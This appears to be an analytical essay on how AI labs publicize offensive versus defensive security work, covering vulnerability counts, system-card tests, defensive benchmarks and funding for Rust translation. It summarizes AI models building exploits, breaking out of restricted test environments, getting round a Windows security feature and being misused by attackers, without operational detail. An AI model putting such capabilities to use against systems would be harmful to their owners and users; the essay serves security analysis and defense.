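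Less is known about the other Glasswing partners. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported in October that the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. Todd cites Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical. These numbers come from a survey that only some partners answered, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Companies may have good reasons not to disclose unpatched flaws, but without those answers the 129,000 figure shows only how many flaws were found, not how much protection resulted.

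### HAWK

Finding a flaw before anyone depends on the product is better still. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did this with Claude's help when it attacked HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal in July 2026, the same month the attack was published.

This work was offensive because it produced an attack. But no deployed system used HAWK, so withdrawing the proposal fixed the problem completely, and nobody had to install anything. If the world had already adopted HAWK, the same discovery would have started a slow and expensive replacement, like the one Anthropic and OpenAI urged on everyone in December for cryptography already in use.

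Cryptographers invite attacks on proposed standards for this reason. Rohlf's engineers want to give ordinary software similar treatment, and AI makes that more affordable. But HAWK is a poor model for Glasswing's open-source work because Glasswing mostly examines programs that people already run.

### When finding outruns fixing

The pressure on maintainers began before Glasswing. A week before its launch, Willy Tarreau, who helps handle Linux kernel security reports, described the pressure in a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Two years earlier, his team had received two or three reports a week. In 2025 it received about ten a week, and the increase was all worthless AI output. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in more maintainers.

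Tarreau found this tiring but not hopeless. Kernel developers usually fixed the reported bugs within a few days, and he suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them. If so, the reports partly reflect a backlog of old bugs that will eventually run out. But the kernel has many more developers than most open-source projects. A small library may have one maintainer working in the evenings. Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers had asked it to slow down.

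Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up either. In October the company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and it had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. Both approaches shift the work of checking findings from Anthropic to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the networking software curl and was unimpressed by Mythos Preview in the spring, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November 6. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were real but of low severity.

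A released patch may not have reached the hospital with the image scanner. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Until users install the fix, attackers can use AI to work backwards from it to the flaw.

### Google's figures on discovery and exploitation

The best recent data on whether attackers are benefiting comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January to August. According to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story about the report, software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Over the eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

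Google's analysts attribute the rise to quick attacks on serious flaws rather than to a surge in zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and public announcements than to hunt for new flaws. In one of their examples, which began as defensive work, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of the public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw, and five more groups followed within the week. Some of the intruders stole data. Organizations were harmed even though the agent had found the flaw before these groups are known to have used it.

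In *Google*, another story on the same report, Kovacs (2026) adds that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Such flaws are more valuable to both attackers and defenders, so delaying a patch does more harm.

The figures don't show that AI discovery caused the extra attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. VulnCheck counts 2 exploited vulnerabilities among the 442 that Anthropic found. A 1.3% rate would give about six, so the lower count may be due to chance.

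Garrity takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also be low because attackers ignore flaws that most users have already patched. Even if attackers keep exploiting the same share of disclosed flaws, they will exploit twice as many if the number disclosed doubles, and each one is an emergency for anyone who hasn't updated.

### When finding a flaw protects people

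The labs reply that the trouble is temporary. Anthropic admits that a period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly brings new risks, but it expects developers eventually to catch most flaws before release. It has also partnered with a program that helps open-source maintainers sort through reports. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), published a week after the Mythos launch, Google executive Francis deSouza likewise expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once these tools are part of ordinary development, with a "critical window of risk" until then.

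That is a reasonable forecast for new code at companies that can afford the tools. It is less convincing for old code that few people maintain. Anthropic's list of suspected flaws grew by almost 12,000 between September and November, while maintainers patched about 200. The list no doubt grew partly because the company scanned more software.

If the browser company finds that the image library is missing a check, its customers benefit, because the same engineers can fix the flaw and send out an update that installs itself overnight. The hospital's scanner may not get the fix for years, so the discovery helps the hospital only if an attacker would soon have found the flaw anyway.

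That condition holds more often as capable models spread. Tarreau's team now sees two people independently report the same bug every day, which it had never seen before. If two honest researchers find a flaw in the same week, a criminal can find it too. Keeping quiet then protects no one, so it makes sense to report the flaw even to an overworked maintainer. But a lab still has to choose which flaws to report first, because a hundred reports that a maintainer can act on will protect more people than 5,000 unchecked ones.

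Receiving an exploit privately can help maintainers decide which report to open first. Mythos Preview built one for wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have since released a fix. Helping maintainers prioritize is a good defensive reason to build exploits and send them to the people who can act on them, but it doesn't justify putting them at the top of a launch post, because maintainers can write the patch without the public seeing the exploit.

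## How uneven the published record is

Three of the four explanations rest on the premise that labs show more attack than defense, and the fourth is that they don't. Whether they do depends on what one counts. Almost all the tests in system cards are of attack. Anthropic's red team blog also covers more attack than defense, while the labs' security products are mostly for finding and fixing flaws. Translation and proof hardly appear in any of these, although labs have been eager to publicize proofs in mathematics.

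### Anthropic's red team blog

A post's category depends on which of the six kinds of security work the model was doing in the result that comes first in the post's title or summary. The purpose of the work doesn't affect the category, and neither does any advice to defenders at the end.

The Frontier Red Team's blog is a good place to start, because publicizing findings is part of the team's job. In June 2026, Anthropic's index of the blog listed ten posts from the previous twelve months. Four were not about computer security: two described a shop that Claude ran, one a robot dog and one biological risk. These are the other six:

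| Post | Date | Result that comes first | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Toolkits for LLMs | June 2025 | With new tools, models carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers | Exploiting |
| Cyber Evaluations of Claude 4 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 improves notably on tests by Pattern Labs, now Irregular | Exploiting |
| Claude Does Cyber Competitions | August 2025 | Claude often finishes in the top 25% | Exploiting |
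| AI Agents Find Smart Contract Exploits | December 2025 | Three models find vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million | Exploiting |
| Experimenting with AI to Defend Critical Infrastructure | January 2026 | Claude speeds up simulated attacks on a water plant | Borderline |
| Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits | June 2026 | How far models speed up exploits for publicly known flaws | Exploiting |

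The water plant study is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, on adversary emulation. This means copying a particular attacker or attack to see where a system's defenses fail. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of attack tools and had it attack a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant, which the laboratory runs for CISA. They estimate that Claude reconstructed the attack in three hours instead of several weeks. When one of its tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude detected the failure and got past the feature another way.

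The speed matters to defenders because they need to rerun the attack each time they change something, which is feasible if a reconstruction takes three hours but not if it takes weeks. That is a good reason to call the work defensive. But Anthropic reports only how quickly Claude rebuilt the attack, not how many weaknesses the plant's defenders found or closed, or whether any attack failed after they made changes. Under the sorting rule, the post therefore counts as exploiting. If it were classified by purpose instead, five of the six posts would still be about exploits.

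The published record is about as uneven even if finding flaws counts as defense. The summary of the smart contract post mentions finding vulnerabilities, but the $4.6 million figure measures what the models could have stolen.

Six posts are a small sample, and the index is incomplete. It omits the April assessment of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's May post introducing new exploit benchmarks, both of which would make the record more lopsided. It also omits *Building AI for cyber defenders*, from autumn 2025, which would make the record less lopsided. In that post, Anthropic described its work on Claude's defensive skills and tried to measure one of them, patching. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 patch flaws from the CyberGym benchmark, then had Claude compare those patches with ones written by human programmers. Claude judged 15% of its patches equivalent to the human ones. Anthropic pointed out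 that there is often more than one good way to fix a flaw, so some of the other 85% may have been fine. A model's grades of its own patches are weak evidence of their quality, but Anthropic was already trying to score patches in 2025.

### Posts that mix attack and defense

OpenAI's December 2025 post on cyber resilience is borderline for a different reason. It is mostly about helping defenders, but it counts as an offensive demonstration under the sorting rule because it opens with capture-the-flag scores. It might be fairer to call it a defensive announcement that uses attack scores to explain why defense is urgent.

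The November 2026 launch of a specialized security model is even more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model finds exploitable vulnerabilities and develops fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) collects the main figures. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup. It also found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than previously thought. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards.

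All of these numbers measure finding or exploiting flaws. OpenAI advertises the model's fixes, but the figures Bot Mutiny collected don't include how many fixes the model wrote or how many worked. Here the result does depend on whether finding flaws counts as offense or defense. Someone who shares Rohlf's view would count the Firefox work as defense and could point to the patches that followed, but would still count the Linux figures as offense.

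Labs also publish reports about attackers they have caught using their models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's staff detected the activity, banned the accounts and used Claude to analyze the evidence. This is detection and response, close to what Taggart wanted to see. The report showed both defense and offense, but its most memorable figure was that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the attackers' work.

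### Products and agents that fix code

Labs also showcase defensive work, and the clearest example is Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities. When DeepMind introduced it in October 2025, the headline result was 72 security fixes contributed over six months to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed the patches before submitting them.

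Google DeepMind also used CodeMender to add annotations to libwebp, a widely used image library written in C. The annotations make the compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable code) insert bounds checks. In 2023, attackers used a memory error in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Google DeepMind wrote that the annotations would have made this flaw unexploitable, along with most similar ones in the annotated code. This approach is halfway between patching and translation. The library stays in C, so it doesn't gain all the guarantees of Rust, but the annotations protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

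In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, another of its projects, which looks for flaws, had found a vulnerability in SQLite, a very common database, that attackers already knew about and were about to use. The sorting rule would class this as flaw finding, but Google presented it as preventing an attack. If Google's account is right, the discovery protected people immediately.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell tools for securing code but tend to lead with the number of flaws found. When OpenAI introduced Aardvark in October 2025, it reported that the tool had found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects. OpenAI launched its successor, Codex Security, in March 2026, reporting 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from a month of scanning. A month later, OpenAI said the tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. Anthropic launched Claude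 Code Security in February 2026, citing more than 500 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in open-source code, and published patch counts for Claude Security only later.

Timing explains some of the unevenness. On launch day, a company knows how many flaws its tool has found, but customers may take months to fix them. CodeMender's launch could feature patches because Google DeepMind had spent six months getting them accepted before announcing the tool.

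Labs have publicized patching repeatedly and detection occasionally, so the claim that they ignore defense is too broad. They have publicized code translation more rarely. The few examples include Google's rewrite of giflib and the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust.

### What the system cards measure

The imbalance is much greater in system cards than in product launches. A company can choose which products to launch, but a system card is supposed to be a fairly complete account of what the company tested.

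The cyber chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card, which OpenAI published in September 2026, has eleven sets of results. Nine come from exploits or simulated attacks. These are ExploitBench, a version of it with newer flaws, ExploitGym, a test of breaking out of restricted environments, two expert-supervised attacks on real software and three groups of tests by Irregular. The tenth, SEC-bench Pro, measures how well models find flaws, using 183 known vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The last, SRE-Bench, measures reverse engineering, or working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. Attackers use it to find weaknesses and defenders to understand malware. With four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

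| Cyber results in the system card | Exploiting | Flaw finding | Reverse engineering | Patching, detecting, translating or proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If flaw finding and reverse engineering both count as defense, the Astra total becomes nine offensive and two defensive. Some of the nine tests also had a protective purpose. For the breakout test, OpenAI modeled 22 targets on software like that in its own systems to learn where those systems needed strengthening. Astra broke through 10 of them and Sol one. As with the water plant, the reported result is an attack, and the reader doesn't learn what OpenAI did about it.

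The chapter covers repair but doesn't score it. In the expert-supervised tests, Astra had to find unknown flaws in real products and exploit them without hints from the experts. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It exploited an operating system in less than 12 hours. Afterwards, the company asked Astra to write patches and reported the flaws to the maintainers. The chapter gives the hours for each attack but doesn't report how long the patches took or whether the maintainers could use them.

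OpenAI also used repair to improve the grading of SEC-bench Pro. The public grader sometimes misidentified which part of the code had caused a crash, so OpenAI added an AI agent that can check whether repairing the suspected files stops the crash. It uses the repair only to confirm that the model being tested found the right flaw.

OpenAI does score repair in a different chapter of the same card. To see how much its models could speed up AI research, it gave them 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, which would be 32 of the 41. So OpenAI can grade debugging on realistic code, and it publishes the result when it regards the skill as a possible danger. This fits better with the view that system cards report danger than with the view that repair is too hard to score.

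Anthropic's cards have a similar emphasis. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five tests of its own and an outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated network. Four of the five, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench and a Firefox test, measure exploits or whole attacks. The fifth, OSS-Fuzz, comes closest to testing flaw finding, with models searching open-source programs. The results Anthropic singles out in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test.

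Google DeepMind explained in its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro (an older model than the current Gemini 4) that its work on cyber risk focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of serious attacks. Measuring patching would not answer that question. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) likewise includes cyber tests for deciding whether the models have reached the Critical level, alongside some "additional informational assessments".

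Government testers also concentrate on attack. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Many such tests contain a planted weakness, but the designers of this one had reviewed the network's security and intended to leave no way in. Both models got through it anyway. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users should not be able to get the same result. To learn how to design such a network, a company would need the opposite test, in which the model improves the design until attackers fail.

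This pattern predates the latest models. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July 2025 review of the companies' tests by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed 58 capture-the-flag challenges in Anthropic's system card, plus three simulated networks and 39 challenges from the Cybench benchmark. A later edition that year described one company's tests as covering reconnaissance, the making and use of tools, and operational security, which for an attacker means not getting caught. Because the review was about dangerous capabilities, the institute would not have looked for defensive tests, but it did cover the companies' main published safety documents.

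### Benchmarks for defense

Good tests of patching and translation have existed since the spring of 2025, so a lack of tests doesn't excuse labs for not reporting results.

The best-known attack benchmark, Cybench, is older. It appeared in August 2024 and consists of 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) note in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that AI companies have widely adopted it. CVE-Bench followed in March 2025 and tests whether models can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications. CyberGym, released that June, tests whether they can reproduce known flaws.

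Defensive benchmarks arrived at about the same time. In April 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, which has 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs for models to repair. CRUST-Bench, from the same month, contains 100 C projects to translate into Rust, each with an interface the translation must have and tests it must pass. VERINA, from May 2025, has 189 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model has to produce a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding*, from September 2025, is much larger, with 12,504 specifications in three languages. Vericoding means generating code together with a proof of its correctness. In 2026 Microsoft added CTI-REALM, the test of writing rules to detect attacks.

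| Benchmark | Appeared | Kind of work | Use by labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | Exploiting | Widespread |
| CVE-Bench | March 2025 | Exploiting | OpenAI, until it retired the test in September 2026 |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | Flaw finding | Anthropic, including at the launch of Fable 5 |
| AutoPatchBench | April 2025 | Patching | Not in the cyber chapters for Astra or Opus 5 |
| CTI-REALM | 2026 | Detecting | Mentioned without a score at the launch of Mythos Preview |
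| CRUST-Bench | April 2025 | Translating | Not in either cyber chapter |
| VERINA | May 2025 | Proving | Not in either cyber chapter |
| Vericoding | September 2025 | Proving | Not in either cyber chapter |

A Microsoft executive quoted in the Project Glasswing announcement said that Mythos Preview had improved substantially on CTI-REALM.

Labs adopt attack benchmarks much faster than defensive ones. Anthropic described ExploitGym in May 2026 and reported scores from it in a system card by July, when the defensive benchmarks AutoPatchBench and CRUST-Bench had been available for more than a year. An academic team developed ExploitGym as a successor to CyberGym, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Labs replace attack benchmarks when models get close to the maximum score, which is why OpenAI dropped CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag challenges.

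There are good reasons to leave some of these tests out, but labs have published attack scores despite gaps in the attack benchmarks. Zhuo and colleagues criticize patching benchmarks for covering too few types of flaw and not checking thoroughly enough that the repaired program still works. Their February 2026 table of eleven leading benchmarks has six for attacks and capture-the-flag contests, three for finding or reproducing flaws, two for patching and none for translation or proof. They also find that attack benchmarks omit important steps, such as combining several exploits. The criticism about weak checks doesn't apply to the vericoding benchmark, where a proof checker grades the results.

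Labs may regard defensive work as programming. One of the two patching benchmarks in the table by Zhuo and colleagues is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary bugs that AI companies regularly report as evidence of coding skill. A reader who looked only at the cybersecurity chapters would miss it. Some of the imbalance therefore reflects where labs put the results. They may well also run translation tests without publishing them.

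How well a model fixes ordinary bugs, however, is a poor predictor of how well it fixes security flaws. When Endor Labs had Claude Fable 5 repair real vulnerabilities in June 2026, its code worked in 59.8% of cases but passed the security tests in only 19.0%. Endor Labs observed that the benchmarks in Anthropic's launch graph mostly measured offense and the reproduction of flaws. By September, Fable 5.1's security score in Endor Labs' testing was 36.9%, almost twice as high. Differences in setup may account for part of the gain, but a lab could have announced this kind of progress itself.

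The field's vocabulary may also steer people toward attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) defines a cyber-capable model as one that can perform tasks from offensive security. By this definition, a model that could rewrite every C library in Rust but couldn't break into anything would not count. Most of the thirteen entries in the paper's table of benchmarks are about attacks or capture-the-flag contests, though one includes secure coding. This scope is sensible for a review of how to contain dangerous agents, but a system card that uses the term the same way has no obvious place for defense.

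A benchmark can also score attack and defense together. In Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2025, some contests require agents to do both simultaneously, as in the Hack The Box matches. Models answered about 70% of the written security questions correctly but succeeded in only 20 to 40% of these harder scenarios. Most of the benchmark's more than 10,000 items are multiple-choice questions, so the practical contests are a small part of it. All six team members work for Alias Robotics, which developed an agent framework that the benchmark uses. Still, labs that want to report attack and defense side by side have had an example to follow for over a year.

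### Proofs of theorems

Formal proof is missing from the security showcases, but labs have publicized it heavily elsewhere. Mathematicians had accepted a human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

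Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, followed in October with *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that produced a checked version in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

These announcements rule out the idea that labs avoid proofs because the public finds them boring. They also make it less likely that the models lack the necessary skill, since VERINA's software problems use Lean too. But outsiders can appreciate a famous theorem, like OpenAI's result on pairs of primes, more easily than a verified library. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone that this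 was the right statement to prove.

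## Whether translation and proof get less money

Labs may publish few translations and proofs of software because few people pay for that work. A lab can have a model attack a browser over a few days, but rewriting a library and persuading people to switch to the new version takes a staff and several years. Without funding for that work, labs have little to show, regardless of what their marketing departments prefer. Showcases could also influence funding, if exploits attract attention and funders follow it.

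### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (2025) is the fullest argument that prevention needs more money. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry wrote it for a collection of projects to prepare for advanced AI from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. They ask for $100 million to move 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. A temporary nonprofit with this single goal would choose important libraries that have few maintainers but good tests. It would have AI translate them, check that the new code behaves like the old, and help users switch.

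Bradley and Sastry argue that markets will not pay for this. A company has good reason to secure its own code, but a shared library has thousands of users, and whoever pays for the rewrite gets only a small part of the benefit. One of their examples is dnsmasq, a networking program in most versions of Linux and many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when several memory errors were discovered that let attackers run their own code on those devices.

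This free-rider problem also applies to flaw finding, so it can't explain why translation would get less money. Everyone benefits when somebody scans a shared library for flaws, yet Anthropic still offered up to $100 million in usage credits for such work.

The budget for the Great Refactor suggests a better explanation. Of the $98 million that Bradley and Sastry itemize over five years, about $70 million is for staff and only $5 million is for AI services. Free use of a lab's models, the cheapest thing for it to donate, would therefore cover about a twentieth of the cost. Scanning also leaves a lot of human work unpaid, but a lab can announce the flaws before anyone has done that work. It would have much less to announce with a translation that nobody has checked or adopted.

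### Checking the $2 billion estimate

Bradley and Sastry estimate that securing the 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $4.8 million per exploited incident, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. They also assume that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, the kind Rust prevents. They do not state how many vulnerabilities they expect to remove, but the number follows from the rest:

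- The expected cost of attacks is 0.5% of $4.8 million, or $24,000 per vulnerability.
- Adding the $3,000 fix makes $27,000.
- Since only 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, the average saving is $18,900.
- Dividing $2 billion by $18,900 gives about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per thousand lines.

About 74,000 of these would be memory errors. That number isn't unreasonably high, since Vander Stoep's estimate for Android's C and C++ code would give about 100,000 in the same amount of code.

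The exploitation rate is less certain. At 0.5%, attackers would exploit 370 of the 74,000 memory errors. Google counted only 127 newly disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 across all software, so the rewritten libraries would have to account for almost three years' worth of that total. Exploitation rates also usually describe disclosed flaws, and many flaws in old libraries might otherwise never have been found, though AI is making that less likely.

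The figure for cost per incident may be wrong in the opposite direction, because attackers can use one flaw in a popular library against thousands of victims. Bradley and Sastry estimate that the cleanup after Heartbleed, a 2014 memory error in the encryption library OpenSSL, cost $500 million or more. Four such flaws would account for the entire $2 billion.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but the proposal would save twice its cost even if the savings were a tenth of the estimate.

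It is harder to believe that the money would cover 100 million lines, because that works out at $1 a line, and Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $1,000. The budget includes 15 engineers to validate the translations, so each would be responsible for over 5,000 lines every working day for five years. Bradley and Sastry themselves say human review now takes longer than translation. They plan to automate most of the checking and use experts as the last layer, so nobody would read most of the new code closely.

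If the project rewrote only a tenth of the lines and the other assumptions held, it would still save twice its $100 million cost. If the savings per line were also a tenth of the expected amount, it would recover only $20 million.

### What became of the proposal

In a later call for new projects, IFP reported that Bradley had "secured grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders" to explore founding a nonprofit. IFP gave no amounts, and exploring the idea is a much smaller step than employing the 43 people in the budget. Bradley and Sastry had wanted $50 million to $75 million from the US government, with technology companies covering 30 to 40% of the total. IFP didn't mention government or company funding in its update.

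The government has acted on other ideas from the same collection. According to IFP, Caleb Watney's X-Labs proposal inspired a billion-dollar program at the National Science Foundation. The Great Refactor has had no comparable success. Bradley and Sastry allowed three to five years for it, so even on the shortest schedule, work would have to start almost immediately to finish before 2030.

### Public money

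DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for both flaw finding and translation. For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA (2024) offered $29.5 million in prizes to teams building automated systems to secure open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took second place and $3 million, explains that teams earned points for finding vulnerabilities, proving they existed and patching them correctly. By most definitions the prizes funded defense, but they rewarded repairing old code rather than replacing it.

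The contest may also have helped create businesses. The top three teams told CyberScoop in August 2025 that they would put most of their winnings into further development or look for ways to commercialize their systems. DARPA had set aside another $1.4 million for participants who could show that critical infrastructure was using their technology.

Translation has its own DARPA program, TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"). DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) announced it in July 2024, well before any lab could show a model breaking into a hardened browser. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that a team from four universities in the United States and Britain received a $5 million award under the program.

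Britain is supporting translation on a much smaller scale. In 2026 Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, agreed to fund a three-year PhD at the University of Bristol, with matching money from the public funder UK Research and Innovation. According to *Investing in automated C to Rust translation*, the student will try to build a system that can translate hundreds of thousands of lines of C. Two of Ubuntu's security components will serve as test cases, though Canonical has not promised to use the results. Giving such an ambitious project to one student suggests either that the research is at an early stage or that Canonical is unwilling to spend much on it.

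### Money from labs and donors

Anthropic expected its Glasswing partners to use their credits for detecting vulnerabilities, testing compiled programs, securing devices and penetration testing. It did not mention translation or proof. It gave the $4 million in cash to open-source organizations to help maintainers cope with what the models were finding. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

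In June 2026 OpenAI joined the Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that looks after the Rust language, and agreed to contribute $600,000, including its membership fee (Rust Foundation, 2026). The money beyond the membership fee supports maintainers and the development of the language, which translators need but which does not rewrite any C library. The labs also fund some Rust work that isn't for security. The Rust Project's *Looking for funding* lists OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft as sponsors of a $50,000 project to make certain compiled programs more efficient.

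The Rust Foundation announced another $350,000 for maintainers in August. Some of that may be OpenAI's money, since OpenAI's contribution was partly meant for maintainers, so adding the two figures could double-count it.

Google had earlier given the Rust Foundation $1 million to make Rust and C++ work together more easily. Few companies can replace a large system all at once, but if the two languages work well together, engineers can replace the riskiest parts first. The foundation spent the first phase on research and on consulting programmers, then backed an attempt to add memory safety to C++. The committee that governs C++ supported the goal, but even in the best case the change could not have reached users before 2029. In 2026 the foundation turned to smaller improvements it could deliver sooner. It would be difficult to write an exciting launch post about such slow work, however useful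 it turns out to be.

Private donors pay for some actual rewrites. One example is Prossimo, a project that replaces important internet software with memory-safe versions. *Four Years of Momentum* (2026), from the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), describes the project's support from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, including a $100,000 grant. ISRG is a nonprofit best known for Let's Encrypt, which issues the free certificates that websites use for encryption.

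| Funder and recipient | Date | Amount | Form | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, AI Cyber Challenge | 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | Prizes | Flaw finding and patching |
| Anthropic, Glasswing participants | April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Usage credits | Mostly flaw finding |
| Anthropic, open-source organizations | April 2026 | $4 million | Cash | Help for maintainers with security |
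| DARPA, one TRACTOR team | July 2025 | $5 million | Research award | Translating |
| Google, Rust Foundation | 2024 | $1 million | Cash | Making Rust and C++ work together |
| OpenAI, Rust Foundation | June 2026 | $0.6 million | Cash, including membership | Maintaining Rust |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies, ISRG | 2026 | $0.1 million | Grant | Memory-safe rewrites |

Finding and patching flaws gets $33.5 million in cash, five times the $6.7 million for translation and Rust. Including Anthropic's credits raises the ratio to about twenty to one.

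The first ratio is unreliable because the $5 million is one team's award, not TRACTOR's whole budget. Five more awards of the same size would almost close the gap in cash. The credits are harder to offset, but they're worth less than a $100 million grant. That figure is a maximum at Anthropic's own prices, running the model presumably costs the company less, and credits can't pay maintainers for their time.

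### What the totals leave out

Companies' internal budgets are probably much larger than anything in the table. Google pays engineers to write new Android code in Rust, and IFP notes that Microsoft uses AI and other tools to translate important code internally. At the salaries in the Great Refactor budget, $6.7 million would employ 24 Rust engineers for a year. One large company could spend more than that rewriting its own software without announcing it. The labs' spending on attack tests is hidden too, since no grant announcement includes the salaries of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

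Large companies pay for prevention in code they own, so the claim that nobody pays for it is too broad. The shortage Bradley and Sastry describe is in shared code, where maintainers have also been slowest to patch the flaws Anthropic reported.

The table also has no figures for venture capital or for ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run DARPA's Information Innovation Office and now advises IFP on its project collection, so at least one person who controls a public research budget knows this field well.

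Venture capital would be hard to sort by kind of work even with complete figures. XBOW and Irregular sell simulated attacks, but their customers buy them for defense or to measure danger. Axiom Math and its competitor Harmonic build AI that produces machine-checked mathematics, but their investors may be betting on scientific research and never expect the AI to verify an image library. Code Metal, which translates software between programming languages, is closer to the Great Refactor, but it works for paying customers. Its success would show that companies will pay to have their own code translated, a point Bradley and Sastry already accept.

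One philanthropic pledge could provide far more than all these sums. IFP reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. Resilience means helping society withstand the harm that AI might do, which could include rewriting C libraries, securing hospitals or many other things. The entire Great Refactor would cost 0.4% of the pledge.

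### Why proof is harder to fund

None of the money in the table is specifically for proving software correct. The Great Refactor budget includes three formal verification experts, compared with 15 engineers to validate translations. IFP's call for new projects lists benchmarks and training environments for formal verification among the projects it wants. IFP accepts only projects that it thinks won't happen soon enough otherwise, so it evidently doubts that labs will build these quickly without outside help.

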